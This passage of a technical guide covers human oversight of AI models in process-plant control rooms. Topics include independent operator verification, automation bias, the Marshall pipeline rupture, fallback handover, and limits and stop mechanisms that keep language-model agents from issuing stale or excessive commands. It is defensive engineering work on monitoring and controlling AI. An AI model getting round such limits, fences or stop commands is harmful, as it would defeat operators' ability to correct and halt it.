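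| First responder | Board operator | Model owner on call |
| Deadline | Acknowledge by minute 2; decide by minute 9 | Acknowledge within an hour; report by the next working day |
| Evidence | Separate pressure gauge; state of the boilers | Sensor data, recent errors, model version |
| Next person | Second operator at minute 2; supervisor informed | Backup owner, then process engineer |
| Default if nobody answers | Start the standby boiler at minute 9 | Keep the model out of service |
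| Closure | Separate gauge normal for 30 minutes; cause recorded | Cause found, repair tested, operators told |

The decision deadline is counted back from when the boiler must be running. The boiler takes three minutes to start, so the latest time to begin is minute 9. The fifteen minutes allowed for resolving the imaginary reactor alert would be too long here, so a plant should set a separate deadline for each type of alert.

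There is time for only one handover. If the board operator has not acknowledged the alert by minute 2, it goes to a second operator, who will finish at minute 11 if they need the full nine minutes. The second operator must be nearby and already know the steam system, which rules out a manager at home. Fitzpatrick and colleagues also point out that a message sent to the control room may not reach operators walking around the plant.

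The default action should be the one with the lower expected cost. In steady running, starting the boiler costs less than the expected loss from an unanswered alert, so the default is to start it. During start-up the reverse is true, so the default should be to leave the boiler off. If the protocol doesn't set a default, the boiler will probably stay off in both situations.

ISA's *Guidelines for Non-alarm Notifications* (2023) covers messages to people other than operators. Most reports about a faulty model should go to those people, because the operator should not have to diagnose the software while pressure may be falling. The process may still be unsafe when the model is faulty. If the crew had stopped checking during the night alert as soon as they suspected the flow meter, they would have known that the forecast was doubtful but not whether the reactor was in danger.

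### The Marshall pipeline rupture

Confusing the two questions can have severe consequences. On 25 July 2010, cracks in a corroded section of an Enbridge oil pipeline caused it to rupture near Marshall, Michigan. Staff at the control centre in Edmonton, Alberta, did not realise what had happened for more than 17 hours, and they restarted the line twice. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) puts the spill at about 843,000 gallons, 81 per cent of it pumped during the two restarts, and the clean-up cost at more than $767 million.

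Enbridge's leak detector used a physical model of the pipeline and predates machine learning in control rooms, so it is relevant here for how people handled its output. The software calculated the expected flow and pressure in each section and compared them with meter readings. When too much oil seemed to be missing, it raised an alarm for a specialist analyst to interpret. It was known to be unreliable during column separation, when a pocket of vapour forms in the line.

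The first leak alarm came within five minutes of the rupture, during a planned shutdown. The analyst attributed it to column separation. It soon cleared by itself, as these alarms did whenever the flow stopped, and nobody discussed it again during the shift. Enbridge required a spoken handover to the next crew but no written record. The incoming operator and a shift lead later told investigators they had not heard about the alarm.

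The new crew restarted the line at 4:04 a.m., and leak alarms resumed eight minutes later. They kept pumping for about an hour, although the pressure leaving the Marshall pump station stayed near zero. By about 5:00 they were pumping in 396,000 gallons of oil an hour, but the receiving terminal had taken in only 71,062 gallons since the restart. The operator told staff at the terminal that either the line had drained or it was leaking.

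After stopping the line, the crew consulted the on-call supervisor. The analyst called the alarms "false", and the supervisor told the crew to try again. The second restart lasted about half an hour and went no better.

The third crew looked at the pressure records and became suspicious. At 10:16 a shift lead asked a regional manager whether to send somebody to walk along the pipeline. The manager was against it, partly because nobody had phoned to report a leak, and agreed to another restart. Residents had been calling the emergency number about a strong smell since the previous evening, but the dispatchers had not contacted Enbridge. At 11:17 a gas utility worker called the control centre to report oil in a creek.

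Enbridge already had rules that should have stopped this:

| Rule | What happened | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down if a problem remains unexplained after ten minutes | Both restarts ran longer | Staff were used to exceeding the limit, and a shift lead used a draft procedure that delayed the start of the ten minutes |
| Shut down and notify field staff after three signs of a leak | Three signs appeared within minutes of the rupture | The line was already stopping, and staff blamed the shutdown for the alarms |
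| If column separation persists, have field staff check for a leak before restarting | Nobody went to look | The supervisor accepted the analyst's explanation |
| Operators may stop the flow on their own authority | The operator had doubts but restarted the line | The team deferred to the analyst |

Enbridge had adopted the ten-minute rule after a 1991 spill in Minnesota, when its staff had also mistaken a rupture for column separation. Its emergency plan assumed that the control centre would recognise a leak and close the valves within eight minutes. The company was therefore relying on a rule that its operators were used to breaking. The NTSB describes this as a culture that accepted departures from procedure.

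Much of the problem came from the word "false", because control-room staff treated a judgement about the software as a judgement about the pipeline. Under Enbridge's instructions, an analyst who found column separation was supposed to report that the software was unreliable and let the operator decide whether to start the line. The staff instead expected a verdict of "valid" or "false", and their procedures allowed a restart without approval after a false alarm. The NTSB found that staff gave the analyst's interpretation more weight than direct signs of a leak, such as zero pressure.

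The staff's experience made the mistake easier to make. One analyst estimated that three in five of the calls he received concerned column separation. But Line 6B, the pipeline that ruptured, had only three column-separation alarms on record, none of them near Marshall, where the land is fairly flat. The staff applied an explanation that was usually right across the network to a place where it was unlikely.

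Fewer alarms would probably not have prevented this, because the analysts averaged only 1.6 to 4.2 calls per 12-hour shift that year. Enbridge had trained control-room staff mainly as individuals, and the NTSB recommended training them as teams, twice a year, to recognise and respond to emergencies.

Several parts of the steam-header protocol guard against the same errors. If an alert disappears, the case stays open until somebody confirms normal pressure on a separate gauge. The deadline runs from the first alert, and a new estimate can't restart it. A written handover should list every open case, and anyone who takes over a decision should look for new evidence before accepting the previous explanation.

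A strict rule that stops a major pipeline after every leak alarm would be expensive when most alarms are false. At Marshall, however, the line was already stopped before each restart, so looking for a leak would only have delayed the restart. After the call at 11:17, an employee from Enbridge's maintenance shop in the town took only 24 minutes to confirm that there was oil on the ground.

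## Making operator verification an independent check

The steam-header protocol gives the operator four minutes to verify an alert. That time is useful only if the check could contradict the model, as the mechanical gauge and the separate thermometer did in the night alert, when the flow meter failed.

### Five ways to check

The quickest good check is to read a second sensor that measures the same quantity and is not an input to the model. The two sensors can still fail together if they share a power supply or a blocked connection to the pipe, or if a technician calibrated both against the same faulty reference.

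A balance compares what enters a piece of equipment with what leaves it. Suppose 30 tonnes of cooling water an hour normally enter the reactor's jacket at 20 °C and leave at 30 °C. If the flow fell to 20 tonnes an hour and carried away the same heat, each tonne would warm by 15 °C instead of 10 °C and leave at 35 °C. An outlet reading of 30 °C therefore contradicts a flow meter reading of 20 tonnes an hour. This check works only while the reactor's temperature is steady, because a reactor that is heating up stores some of the heat.

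A mass balance works the same way with quantities of material. The crew at Marshall had one available, since they were pumping in far more oil than the terminal received. A small gap is weaker evidence. If two flow meters can each be off by 2 per cent, a 3 per cent difference between them may be only measurement error.

The operator can also look at the trends of linked variables. When cooling fails, the controller opens the cooling valve further and the jacket gets warmer. But the model probably learned from these same signals, so their agreement with it adds little, and disagreement is more informative.

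A field operator can read a mechanical gauge or listen to a pump without relying on the control system's sensors or wiring. This check takes longer and may send the operator towards the hazard.

A colleague's opinion is independent only if they look at separate evidence before hearing the operator's conclusion. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a paper on AI in nuclear safety reviews, Stein (2026) cites an experiment in which teams did no better than individuals at responding to problems that automation had failed to flag.

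The table ranks the checks by independence, with rough times that will vary between plants:

| Check | Independence from the model | Minutes | What can spoil it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field visit to a mechanical gauge | Very high | 5–15 | No one free to go; danger near the equipment |
| Second sensor that the model does not use | High | Under 1 | Shared pipe connection, power supply or calibration |
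| Mass or energy balance | Medium to high, depending on the meters | 2–5 | Unsteady process; meter error |
| Colleague | Medium with separate evidence, otherwise low | 2–5 | Hearing the first explanation beforehand |
| Trends in linked variables | Low | 1–2 | The model uses the same signals |

A separate pressure gauge suits the steam header because it is fast and independent. Checking all 570 alerts a year would take less than ten hours at a minute each. Ten-minute field visits would take 95 hours, and each would use up most of a 12-minute warning. For each type of recommendation, the plant should choose the check in advance by listing the model's most important inputs and finding a check that uses none of them.

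### What a shared sensor costs

The steam model's alerts are mostly false, so operators expect to reject them. Operators find it harder to keep checking when a model is usually right. Suppose the reactor model makes 1,000 feed recommendations a year and 50 of them (5 per cent) are wrong. A fully independent check that catches 80 per cent of errors stops 40 of them. The other 10 pass, which is 1 per cent of all recommendations.

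Now suppose that half of the errors come from a sensor that the operator also uses for the check. Those 25 errors look correct to the operator, and all of them pass. The check catches 20 of the remaining 25 and misses 5, so 30 wrong recommendations pass, or 3 per cent. In general:

Share passing = *e* × [*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*)]

Here *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *s* is the share of those errors that the check cannot detect because it uses the same source as the model, and *c* is the share of the remaining errors that the check catches.

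| Check on 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong | Wrong ones that pass |
|---|---|
| Independent, catches 80% | 10 |
| Half the errors come from a shared sensor | 30 |
| Same shared sensor, but the check catches 95% of the other errors | 26 |
| Same shared sensor, and a colleague repeats the 80% check | 26 |
| Independent, but operators do it only 60% of the time | 26 |

Checking more carefully or adding a second checker barely helps while the operator and the model rely on the same sensor. Either change would catch about 4 more errors a year, whereas replacing the source of evidence would catch 20 more. The last row shows that skipping a good check 40 per cent of the time lets 16 more errors pass.

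A check can also reject good advice. If it wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the 950 correct recommendations, there will be about 48 mistaken rejections alongside the 40 justified ones. More than half of all rejections would then be wrong, for the same reason that most steam alerts are false. When there is time, a rejection should therefore lead to another independent reading before anyone concludes that the model has failed.

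### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on its lack of a warning, instead of looking for other evidence. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. FirstEnergy's operators made this error before the 2003 blackout, after their alarm software had stalled. In an error of commission, people follow the machine's wrong advice even though other evidence contradicts it.

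Stein describes cockpit simulations in which pilots made errors of commission by shutting down an engine in response to a false automated alert. They had said beforehand that they would not do this, so asking operators whether they would check a recommendation is a poor way to find out whether they do.

The bias can grow as a model improves, because people learn that checking rarely finds anything. An operator who handles 180 of the reactor model's recommendations in a year would receive about nine wrong ones, with weeks of good advice between them. Stein calls the result learned carelessness. According to the reviews Stein cites, experts are less prone to automation bias than novices, but not immune.

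Checking alerts doesn't prevent errors of omission, because in those cases the model has raised no alert to check. The crew could also read the separate steam gauge every hour, whether or not there is an alert. If signs of trouble appear 12 minutes before an upset, an hourly check has a one in five chance of falling in that time, so it would catch about one of the five upsets the model misses each year. If each check takes a minute, this would take 146 hours a year. That may be worthwhile when an upset costs $100,000, but the ordinary low-pressure alarm would still have to cover the other missed upsets.

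### AI advice in a simulated formaldehyde plant

The experiment closest to a chemical control room used a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. *Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes its 92 participants, who were split into four groups. The baseline group had paper procedures and no help in telling which alarms mattered most. The second group had prioritised alarms, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both plus AI advice.

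Each participant handled three faults, in sessions of 15 to 18 minutes. First, a pressure controller failed on the methanol tank. Then the tank's main nitrogen supply failed. Finally, a temperature controller failed, and other alarms followed while the reactor was at risk of overheating.

The AI adviser combined two models. One used the plant's physical equations to diagnose the fault and recommend a range for the new setting. The other, trained by trial and error, picked an exact value, which the screen showed only if it fell within that range. For example, the recommended nitrogen flow might be 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour and the exact value 5.6. The range check would block a wildly wrong value, but both models depended on the plant's measurements, so a faulty sensor could have made both wrong.

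Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, compared the 25 people who had AI advice with the 23 who had only prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures. The average times below cover 21 people from each group:

| Fault | First action, without and with advice | Corrective action, without and with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure controller | 276 and 107 seconds | 339 and 259 seconds |
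| Nitrogen supply | 267 and 63 seconds | 361 and 155 seconds |
| Temperature controller, with many alarms | 190 and 117 seconds | 788 and 680 seconds |

The group with advice was faster in every case. The difference in speed was statistically significant for first actions on the first two faults, but for corrective actions only on the nitrogen fault. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) also reports that the settings chosen with AI advice were closer to those in the written procedures.

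Even so, Abbas and colleagues found little difference in the two groups' outcomes, which they classified by whether the plant stayed safe, shut down, overheated its reactor or let air into the tank. Perhaps the slower group usually still acted in time. Overall workload did not differ significantly either, though people given advice reported less frustration.

Participants with AI advice had lower situation awareness (knowing what the plant is doing and what it will do next) when researchers questioned them during the run, but a questionnaire afterwards showed no significant difference. Abbas and colleagues report increased awareness in their abstract, but their results suggest the opposite. Some of the difference during the run may come from the timing of the questions. According to Amazu and colleagues' description of the data, researchers questioned the other groups at around the sixth,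 eighth and twelfth minutes, but questioned the AI group right after specific actions.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, report that several participants did not notice the AI's advice at once and many preferred the written procedures. Some turned to the AI only when they had no time to follow a procedure, which is also when they had the least time to check its advice. Others tried to follow both, thought the two conflicted, and gave up on the AI.

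Checking slowed as the situation got worse. When many alarms sounded at once, people with AI advice opened more procedures and took longer to act, and their settings differed more from the AI's recommendations.

The experiment cannot show whether people would catch bad advice, because the researchers treated the AI's advice as correct and counted departures from it as human error. This is its main limitation for operator verification. Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering, and they had only an hour of training and an hour of testing, too little time to develop the habits of someone who has worked with a model for two years.

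### What happens when the advice is wrong

In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and two universities tested how people respond to wrong advice. They had 31 novices, who received course credit, work through an emergency procedure for a loss of power in a nuclear-plant simulator. An automated aid evaluated each step, and participants had to approve or reject its output. The aid was wrong six times in each run of 45 steps. Participants knew that it was highly reliable but not perfect.

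In 17 steps, participants had to check whether an instrument or control was in the required state, and the aid was wrong on two of them. Someone who always accepted the aid's answer would have scored 15 out of 17, or 88 per cent. Participants averaged 95.7 per cent when a blue box marked the exact instrument, and 93.1 per cent when it marked only the surrounding area.

These scores imply a minimum catch rate. Even if participants approved every correct output, they must have rejected an average of 64 per cent of the wrong ones in the easier version and 41 per cent in the harder one. The true rates are higher if they also rejected some correct outputs. The difference between the versions may be due to chance, since the researchers found no significant effect of difficulty on accuracy. (They also report a "dependence" on automation of about 94 per cent for these steps, but their formula counts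 correct rejections too, so this is not the share of advice that people followed.)

At these minimum rates, 18 to 30 of the reactor model's 50 wrong recommendations would pass the check, compared with 10 with the 80 per cent check. The conditions were also fairly easy, because the evidence was on the screen, there was little need to hurry, and an error came up about every seven or eight steps, which regularly reminded people to be careful.

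In another 20 steps, participants approved or rejected a proposed rate of change in the plant's power, with a clear rule to reject anything above 50 megawatts a minute. Their average score was 97.3 per cent, so they caught at least 73 per cent of the wrong proposals. A written limit may make bad advice easier to spot, but both catch rates are minimums, so we can't tell which true rate was higher.

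Participants also had to monitor twelve gauges, and did much worse at this. They were supposed to respond whenever a gauge fell below 20 per cent, but did so only 58 per cent of the time. They rated their workload at about 17 out of 100, so they were not overloaded. Watkins and colleagues suspect that having too little to do made people less alert.

A companion experiment compared having participants approve each step with letting the automation act unless they objected in time. Participants responded faster when they only had to object, but several measures suggested that this was more demanding, perhaps because they had to track how long they had to object. Removing the approval button therefore doesn't necessarily make an operator's job easier.

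Medicine provides more direct evidence of harm. Stein cites a randomised study in which accurate AI advice raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. When explanations accompanied the biased advice, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the starting level, which was not a statistically significant improvement over biased advice alone. This is another reason not to count a dashboard explanation as a check.

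If one piece of advice in twenty were as harmful as the biased advice, clinicians would still gain about 2 to 4 points on average. A plant could see a similar average improvement and overlook the few cases in which people abandoned a correct judgement. Those cases may matter most if they involve a dangerous action.

### Bainbridge's argument about practice

An operator has to know how the reactor responds to a feed cut to judge whether one is wrong. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why automation can erode that knowledge. Designers automate the tasks they understand well and leave the operator to supervise and take over when something unusual happens. But operators learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and their skill fades when they stop.

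Operators also usually take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than in normal running, despite having had less practice. Bainbridge also pointed out that people cannot watch attentively for long when almost nothing happens. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

The poor gauge monitoring in the nuclear simulator supports her point about attention. The evidence that operators lose skills when they work with predictive models is weaker, because neither simulator experiment followed people long enough to measure it. Stein cites the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 as an example of fragile skills. After ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the crew did not make the required manual recovery. Stein also warns against blaming the accident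 on automation bias alone.

Advisory mode may preserve more skill than closed-loop mode, since the operator still makes each change. But an operator who always copies the recommended value gets little practice in choosing one. Losing that skill affects verification as well as taking over, because a crew that can no longer estimate the right feed rate has one less way to notice a wrong one.

### Comparing the remedies

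Four measures could make operators more likely to check properly. The times below are illustrative and assume the reactor model's 1,000 recommendations a year:

| Remedy | Evidence | Time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge before seeing the advice | Plausible, with signs that it is not enough | 2 minutes each, or 33 hours a year | Adds work during the event |
| Record a reading from separate evidence | Mostly argument | Half a minute each, or 8 hours, plus the check itself | Small, but repetitive |
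| Practise without the model | Argument and accident cases | One shift a month for each crew | High during practice |
| Plant errors in drills | Some support from aviation training | 60 drills of 10 minutes, or 10 hours, plus preparation | Mostly outside live operation |

Judging first means that operators write down what they would do before the screen shows the recommendation. Stein proposes this for safety-significant findings, to keep the AI's answer from shaping the reviewer's. It doesn't remove the influence entirely. In the medical studies Stein cites, clinicians answered before consulting the software, but in 6 to 11 per cent of cases they then changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Judging first might still reduce such errors, but those figures don't include a comparison with people who saw the advice straight away.

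Hiding the model's advice until the operator has made a judgment exposes disagreements between them. If the operator would keep the feed at 20 tonnes an hour and the model recommends 18, the plant can require an independent reading before anyone acts. Hiding the advice suits decisions with an hour or more to spare. With a 12-minute steam warning, hiding it for two minutes would use up most of the spare time.

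An evidence field asks the operator to enter a reading from a named instrument before accepting a recommendation. It should ask for a number, such as "local cooling-water pressure", because an operator can tick a box without checking the instrument. In the formaldehyde simulator, participants often forgot even to press the button that acknowledged the AI's advice. In the nuclear simulator, participants had to find and click the right instrument, which made them look at the evidence, but there was no comparison group without this requirement, so we can't tell whether it helped.

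Operators may also enter a plausible number without checking. Stein cites an experiment in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both omission and commission, while following a procedure did not have the same effect. A plant could limit the field to recommendations with serious consequences and have operators sign their judgement. Urgent alerts need an exception, so that an empty field can't prevent someone from starting the standby boiler.

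Practice without the model is the most direct response to Bainbridge's argument, and potentially the most expensive. The steam model is worth about $4.3 million a year when operators check every alert, or $5,900 per 12-hour shift. If each of four crews worked one shift a month without it, the plant would lose up to $283,000 a year. The plant could avoid much of that loss by leaving the model running on the screen of the supervisor, who could step in if the operator missed an upset. Practice in a simulator would avoid the loss entirely, if the simulator behaves enough like the plant.

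Planted errors have the best support of the four. According to Stein's summary of the aviation research, experiencing deliberate failures in training reduces operators' automation bias more than being warned that failures can happen, but does not eliminate it. A drill for a reactor crew could replay the flow meter fault from the night alert among correct recommendations, so that rejecting everything would also be a mistake. Some drills should include an upset without an alert, to test for errors of omission.

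The drills belong in a simulator or on a replay screen that cannot send commands to the plant. If trainers put false recommendations on the live screen, operators might act on one, or later dismiss a real emergency as a drill.

Drills also let the plant replace the assumed 80 per cent catch rate with a measured one, but a precise estimate takes many drills. If operators catch 16 of 20 planted errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is 56 to 94 per cent. Narrowing that to about 10 points either way takes roughly 60 planted errors. The plant should report errors that came from a shared sensor separately, because fixing a poor result there requires another instrument rather than more training.

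## Designing the override and the fallback

An operator who finds that the model is wrong needs a quick way to override it and another way to control the plant afterwards. Both were easy in the night alert because the model was only advisory and the PID controller was already holding the reactor at 150 °C. In closed-loop mode, the operator may have to take over control of a valve while the temperature is changing.

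### Five ways to intervene

An operator can reject a single recommendation, change it, suspend the model, or hand control to the fallback. The last resort is a trip, in which the safety instrumented system shuts the plant down. For the reactor, a plant might assign these actions as follows:

| Action | Example | Who may do it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject one recommendation | Keep the feed at 20 tonnes an hour | Board operator | At once |
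| Change it | Cut the feed to 19 tonnes instead of 18 | Board operator, within normal operating limits | At once |
| Suspend the model | Block its new commands and leave all settings as they are | Board operator or an automatic check | Within seconds |
| Hand over to the fallback | The PID controller takes the cooling valve and the feed returns to 20 tonnes | Board operator or an automatic check | Within seconds, or minutes if the fallback is a manual procedure |
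| Trip | Shut the reactor down at 170 °C | The safety instrumented system, or anyone in the control room with the shutdown button | Within seconds |

Suspending the model doesn't undo the changes it has already made. If it has wrongly cut the feed to 18 tonnes, the feed stays there until somebody restores it. Staff therefore have to decide beforehand which settings the fallback keeps and which it resets. NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, covers this in NE 194, its recommendation on connecting outside control software to a plant's own system. NE 194 describes set sequences for switching the software on and off, the fallback logic for when it stops running, and what to do when only part of it is running.

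A trip is a poor substitute for a fallback because it stops production, and shutting down and restarting a plant are both risky. The model should not be able to change the trip limits or reset a trip.

### Limits on what the model can change

Some overrides should happen automatically. *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) describes software that sits between language-model agents and a real test plant that produces very dry air. The software first checks whether the agent may change the setting and whether the new value is in the permitted range. It then checks whether a person has changed anything recently. Finally, it limits the size of each step, the change per hour and the total change, and enforces a waiting time between changes. If the command passes, the software writes the value, reads it back and records it. Agents working through this software brought the controlled variable into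 its target band in 12 of 14 live runs, so such limits need not prevent useful work.

The reactor feed shows why one limit isn't enough. Suppose the permitted range is 14 to 22 tonnes an hour, and the model may move the feed by half a tonne every ten minutes. It could go from 20 tonnes to 14 in under two hours, and every step would look small. Limiting the change to 1.5 tonnes in any hour would stretch this to more than three hours. Limiting the total change to 2 tonnes from the last value an operator chose would stop the model at 18 until somebody approved a further change.

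The check for recent manual changes prevents the model from reversing an override. If an operator restores the feed at 02:22, the model shouldn't be able to cut it again at 02:25. A plant could lock the model out of a setting for an hour after any manual change to it.

These limits catch commands that are too large or too frequent, but they can miss a small command that is wrong. *OperAItor* (2026), a framework for language-model agents that handle faults in chemical plants, starts with a similar check of formats and ranges. The control system can accept a request that passes this check, but the request may not suit the fault. Another check simulates the next 30 minutes and compares the request with doing nothing. Alhazmi's validator also predicted the effects of changes, but it still allowed a series of them that together shut down the simulated plant, so the limit on total change is worth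 keeping too.

### The watchdog timer

A watchdog timer hands control to the fallback when the model's signals stop arriving, without waiting for a person to act. The dashboard's heartbeat uses the same kind of signal to inform people. The watchdog has to run in the control system, because it would fail along with the model's server if it ran there.

Engineers have to choose how many late signals in a row should trigger the watchdog. Suppose the model sends one signal every minute and 1 per cent arrive late, independently of one another. A watchdog that acts on a single late signal would take control from the model about 14 times a day. Waiting for two in a row would reduce this to about once a week, and waiting for three to about once in two years. Waiting three minutes adds little risk here, because the reactor warms by only half a degree a minute without cooling. Real delays tend to come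 in clusters, so engineers should measure them in shadow mode before setting the timer.

A faulty model may also keep sending the same number. NE 194 therefore includes configurable limits on how fast a value may change and how long it may stay unchanged, alongside limits on the value itself.

### Handing over without a jump

Handover is simplest when the model changes only setpoints, which ABB's product page *800xA APC* describes as normal for model predictive control. The PID controller moves the valve whether or not the model is running, so when the model stops, the setpoint may need correcting but nothing else has to take over the valve.

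If the model moves the valve directly, as at ENEOS, a standby controller has to take over from the valve's current position. According to Gu and colleagues, Liveline's standby PID controller runs in parallel with the learned policy and takes control if the policy is unavailable, produces a setpoint outside its range, or is overridden by an operator. They report that production continued without interruption each time the PID controller took over.

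Running in parallel isn't enough by itself, as the reactor shows. Suppose the standby controller calculates the cooling valve's opening like this:

Opening = stored value + 2 × (temperature − 150)

The stored value is the controller's accumulated correction. It rises by 0.04 percentage points a minute for each degree above 150 °C and falls at the same rate for each degree below. The reactor warms by 0.01 °C a minute for each percentage point by which the opening is less than it needs.

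The model is holding the reactor at 150 °C with the cooling valve 50 per cent open. The standby controller still has a stored value of 30 per cent from the last time it ran, on a cooler day when that was enough. When the operator switches over, the temperature is on target, so the controller sets the valve to 30 per cent. The valve is now 20 percentage points less open than it needs to be, and the reactor starts to warm by 0.2 °C a minute. The controller corrects the error, but the temperature still peaks at about 155.5 °C an hour later. With a stored value of 10 per cent, it would peak at about 161 °C and set off the alarm.

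The remedy is called tracking. While the model controls the valve, the standby controller keeps resetting its stored value so that its output equals the actual valve position. The stored value is 50 at 150 °C and 48 at 151 °C, because the formula adds 2 for the extra degree. In both cases the valve starts at 50 per cent after the handover and moves gradually from there, which engineers call bumpless transfer.

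| Standby controller at the handover | First valve opening | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks the valve | 50% | Temperature stays at 150 °C |
| Stored value of 30 from a cooler day | 30% | Peak of about 155.5 °C |
| Stored value of 10 | 10% | Peak of about 161 °C, with an alarm |
| Stored value of 30, then a day in parallel at 151 °C without tracking | 90% | Reactor starts to cool by 0.4 °C a minute |

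In the last row, the model has held the reactor one degree above the standby controller's setpoint by design. The standby controller has been adding corrections all day for an error it could not remove, a problem known as windup.

A bad handover can also mislead the crew. An operator who sees the temperature climb after switching the model off may blame the fallback and switch the model back on.

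Tracking has a drawback when the model has put the valve in the wrong position. If the model has just closed the valve to 25 per cent, a smooth transfer starts from 25 per cent, and the temperature will still rise by almost 7 °C. In that case, the operator should open the valve by hand before the transfer, or the fallback should move it to a known safe position, even though the valve will jump.

A guideline from VDI, the association of German engineers, includes checks of bumpless transfer and the fallback strategy in the commissioning steps for advanced control. The crew should repeat the handover at different loads, because a single test can pass by chance if the standby controller's old value happens to be right. They should also list the sensors the fallback needs. The PID controller was a good fallback in the night alert because it didn't use the faulty flow meter, but a faulty reactor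 thermometer could have given both it and the model a false reading.

### NAMUR's verification of request

A company may not want outside software, such as an optimiser at head office, to write to the control system at all. NAMUR's recommendation NE 178 lets such software send a request instead, and the plant's own systems decide whether to carry it out. The method is called verification of request. Pakala and Diedrich, in *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept*, demonstrated it on a water tank while NE 178 was still a draft. The outside software asked the plant to stop the flow of water into the tank, and the request went through these steps:

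1. A server checked who had sent the request and whether that sender was allowed to make it.
2. The server tested the request against rules written by the plant's owner.
3. The plant's software translated the request into a specific change, which was to close valve 0041.
4. It checked that the plant was ready, including whether any staff had to be present.
5. It checked the specific change against the tank's current level, which had to be above the midpoint between its minimum and maximum.

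If the minimum were 20 per cent and the maximum 80, the midpoint would be 50, so the plant would accept the request at a level of 65 per cent and refuse it at 45. When a request involves several changes, the plant makes all of them or none.

The sender never needs to know which valve is involved. Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request* says that the final version also lets the sender see how far a request has progressed without revealing internal information.

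The protection depends on the rules the owner writes, and the demonstration had only one tank and two possible requests. Pakala and Diedrich also report that, under NE 178, plants should automate the readiness check and avoid human involvement. That seems reasonable for one valve on a half-full tank. A plant that requires approval of each action would have to keep an operator in that check for an action such as a large feed cut.

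### Cancelling commands that are already queued

Conditions can change between the check and the action. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language-model planner that issues a command to restart a conveyor. Before the command arrives, an operator pauses the line to clear a jam. The command is still correctly formed, but carrying it out would start a conveyor that the operator has deliberately stopped.

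Blocking new decisions wouldn't stop a command the planner has already decided on. The system therefore also records the time of each stop and refuses any command for the same equipment that the planner decided on before then. Its designers call this a fence. The stop skips the usual checks, so a failed database can't delay it.

To test the fence, they delayed a restart command for 40 milliseconds at its final check and sent a stop up to 60 milliseconds after submitting it. They did this 330 times in each of two modes. Without the fence, 238 restart commands went out after the stop in one mode and 245 in the other. With the fence, none did, and every valid command in the control trials still went through. The researchers timed the stops to hit the vulnerable moment, so the counts without the fence don't show how often this would happen in a plant.

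The fence can't stop a command that has already passed its last check. In another test, the operator's pause reached the controller first, and the checking software used a slightly outdated copy of the controller's data. The controller acted on 567 of 1,100 commands although the line was paused. When the controller itself checked the state of the line just before acting, it acted on none.

Even this check can fail when the operator pauses and restarts the line, because an old command then looks valid again. The controller carried out 285 of 1,000 such commands. It refused them all once each command carried a version number that goes up whenever the state of the line changes. The number must count only changes that matter to the command. When it also counted changes in three unrelated signals, between 37 and 100 per cent of valid commands failed. All these tests used software controllers,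 and D'Agati and colleagues leave emergency stops to separate safety equipment.

Commands that wait for approval also need an expiry time, because the conditions that prompted a feed cut, for example, may have changed by the time an operator approves it. In a factory's production records, D'Agati and colleagues found that conditions had changed after a minute for usually fewer than 1 per cent of decisions. After an hour, the figure was 5 to 43 per cent, depending on how the plant scheduled its decisions.

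Cancelling a queue of commands can leave a job half done. For example, if an agent is stopped after raising the reactor feed but before opening the outlet of the tank downstream, the tank keeps filling. The screen should therefore list which commands the system carried out and which it cancelled, and the fallback has to work when the plant is left between steps.

*Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* (Tsipursky, 2026), an opinion article, proposes a drill that a plant could adapt. Staff give an agent several harmless simulated tasks, withdraw its permission halfway through, and then check independently that the queued actions stopped, the agent's credentials no longer work, any tasks it had passed to other programs ended, and the logs recorded it all. Tsipursky warns against accepting a green light on a dashboard as proof. He also wrote a column for water companies,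 *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*, in Water Online.

A plant should test the stop with the agent sending commands to simulated controllers, which the tester reads directly. The stops should come at random moments, because a stop that always falls between two commands would miss the interval when it could fail. If 60 such stops produce no late command, the true failure rate is probably below about 5 per cent. However good the result, a conveyor that could injure somebody needs a separate way to physically isolate it.

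### Good models that stay switched off

An override that is easy to use is also easy to forget. The experience of conventional advanced control suggests that this is common, although the figures come from trade articles that often repeat older sources:

| Source | Finding |
|---|---|
| Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* | Controllers ran 86% of the time on average in a survey cited by Shell, and 77% in a study of ethylene plants |
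| Hydrocarbon Processing's *APC maintenance scheduling* | After 18 to 24 months, more than half of installations performed no better than before installation or were gone |
| Control Global | Without regular maintenance of the models, plants switched off about 65% of projects in the second and third years |

The rows measure different things, so they don't contradict one another. A survey of running time may also leave out controllers that plants have abandoned.

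Many of these operators probably had good reason to switch the controller off. Hydrocarbon Processing lists model drift as a primary cause of the decline. If the model had drifted, the fault lies with whoever should have repaired it. Liveline's override figure also doesn't show whether operators were right to override.

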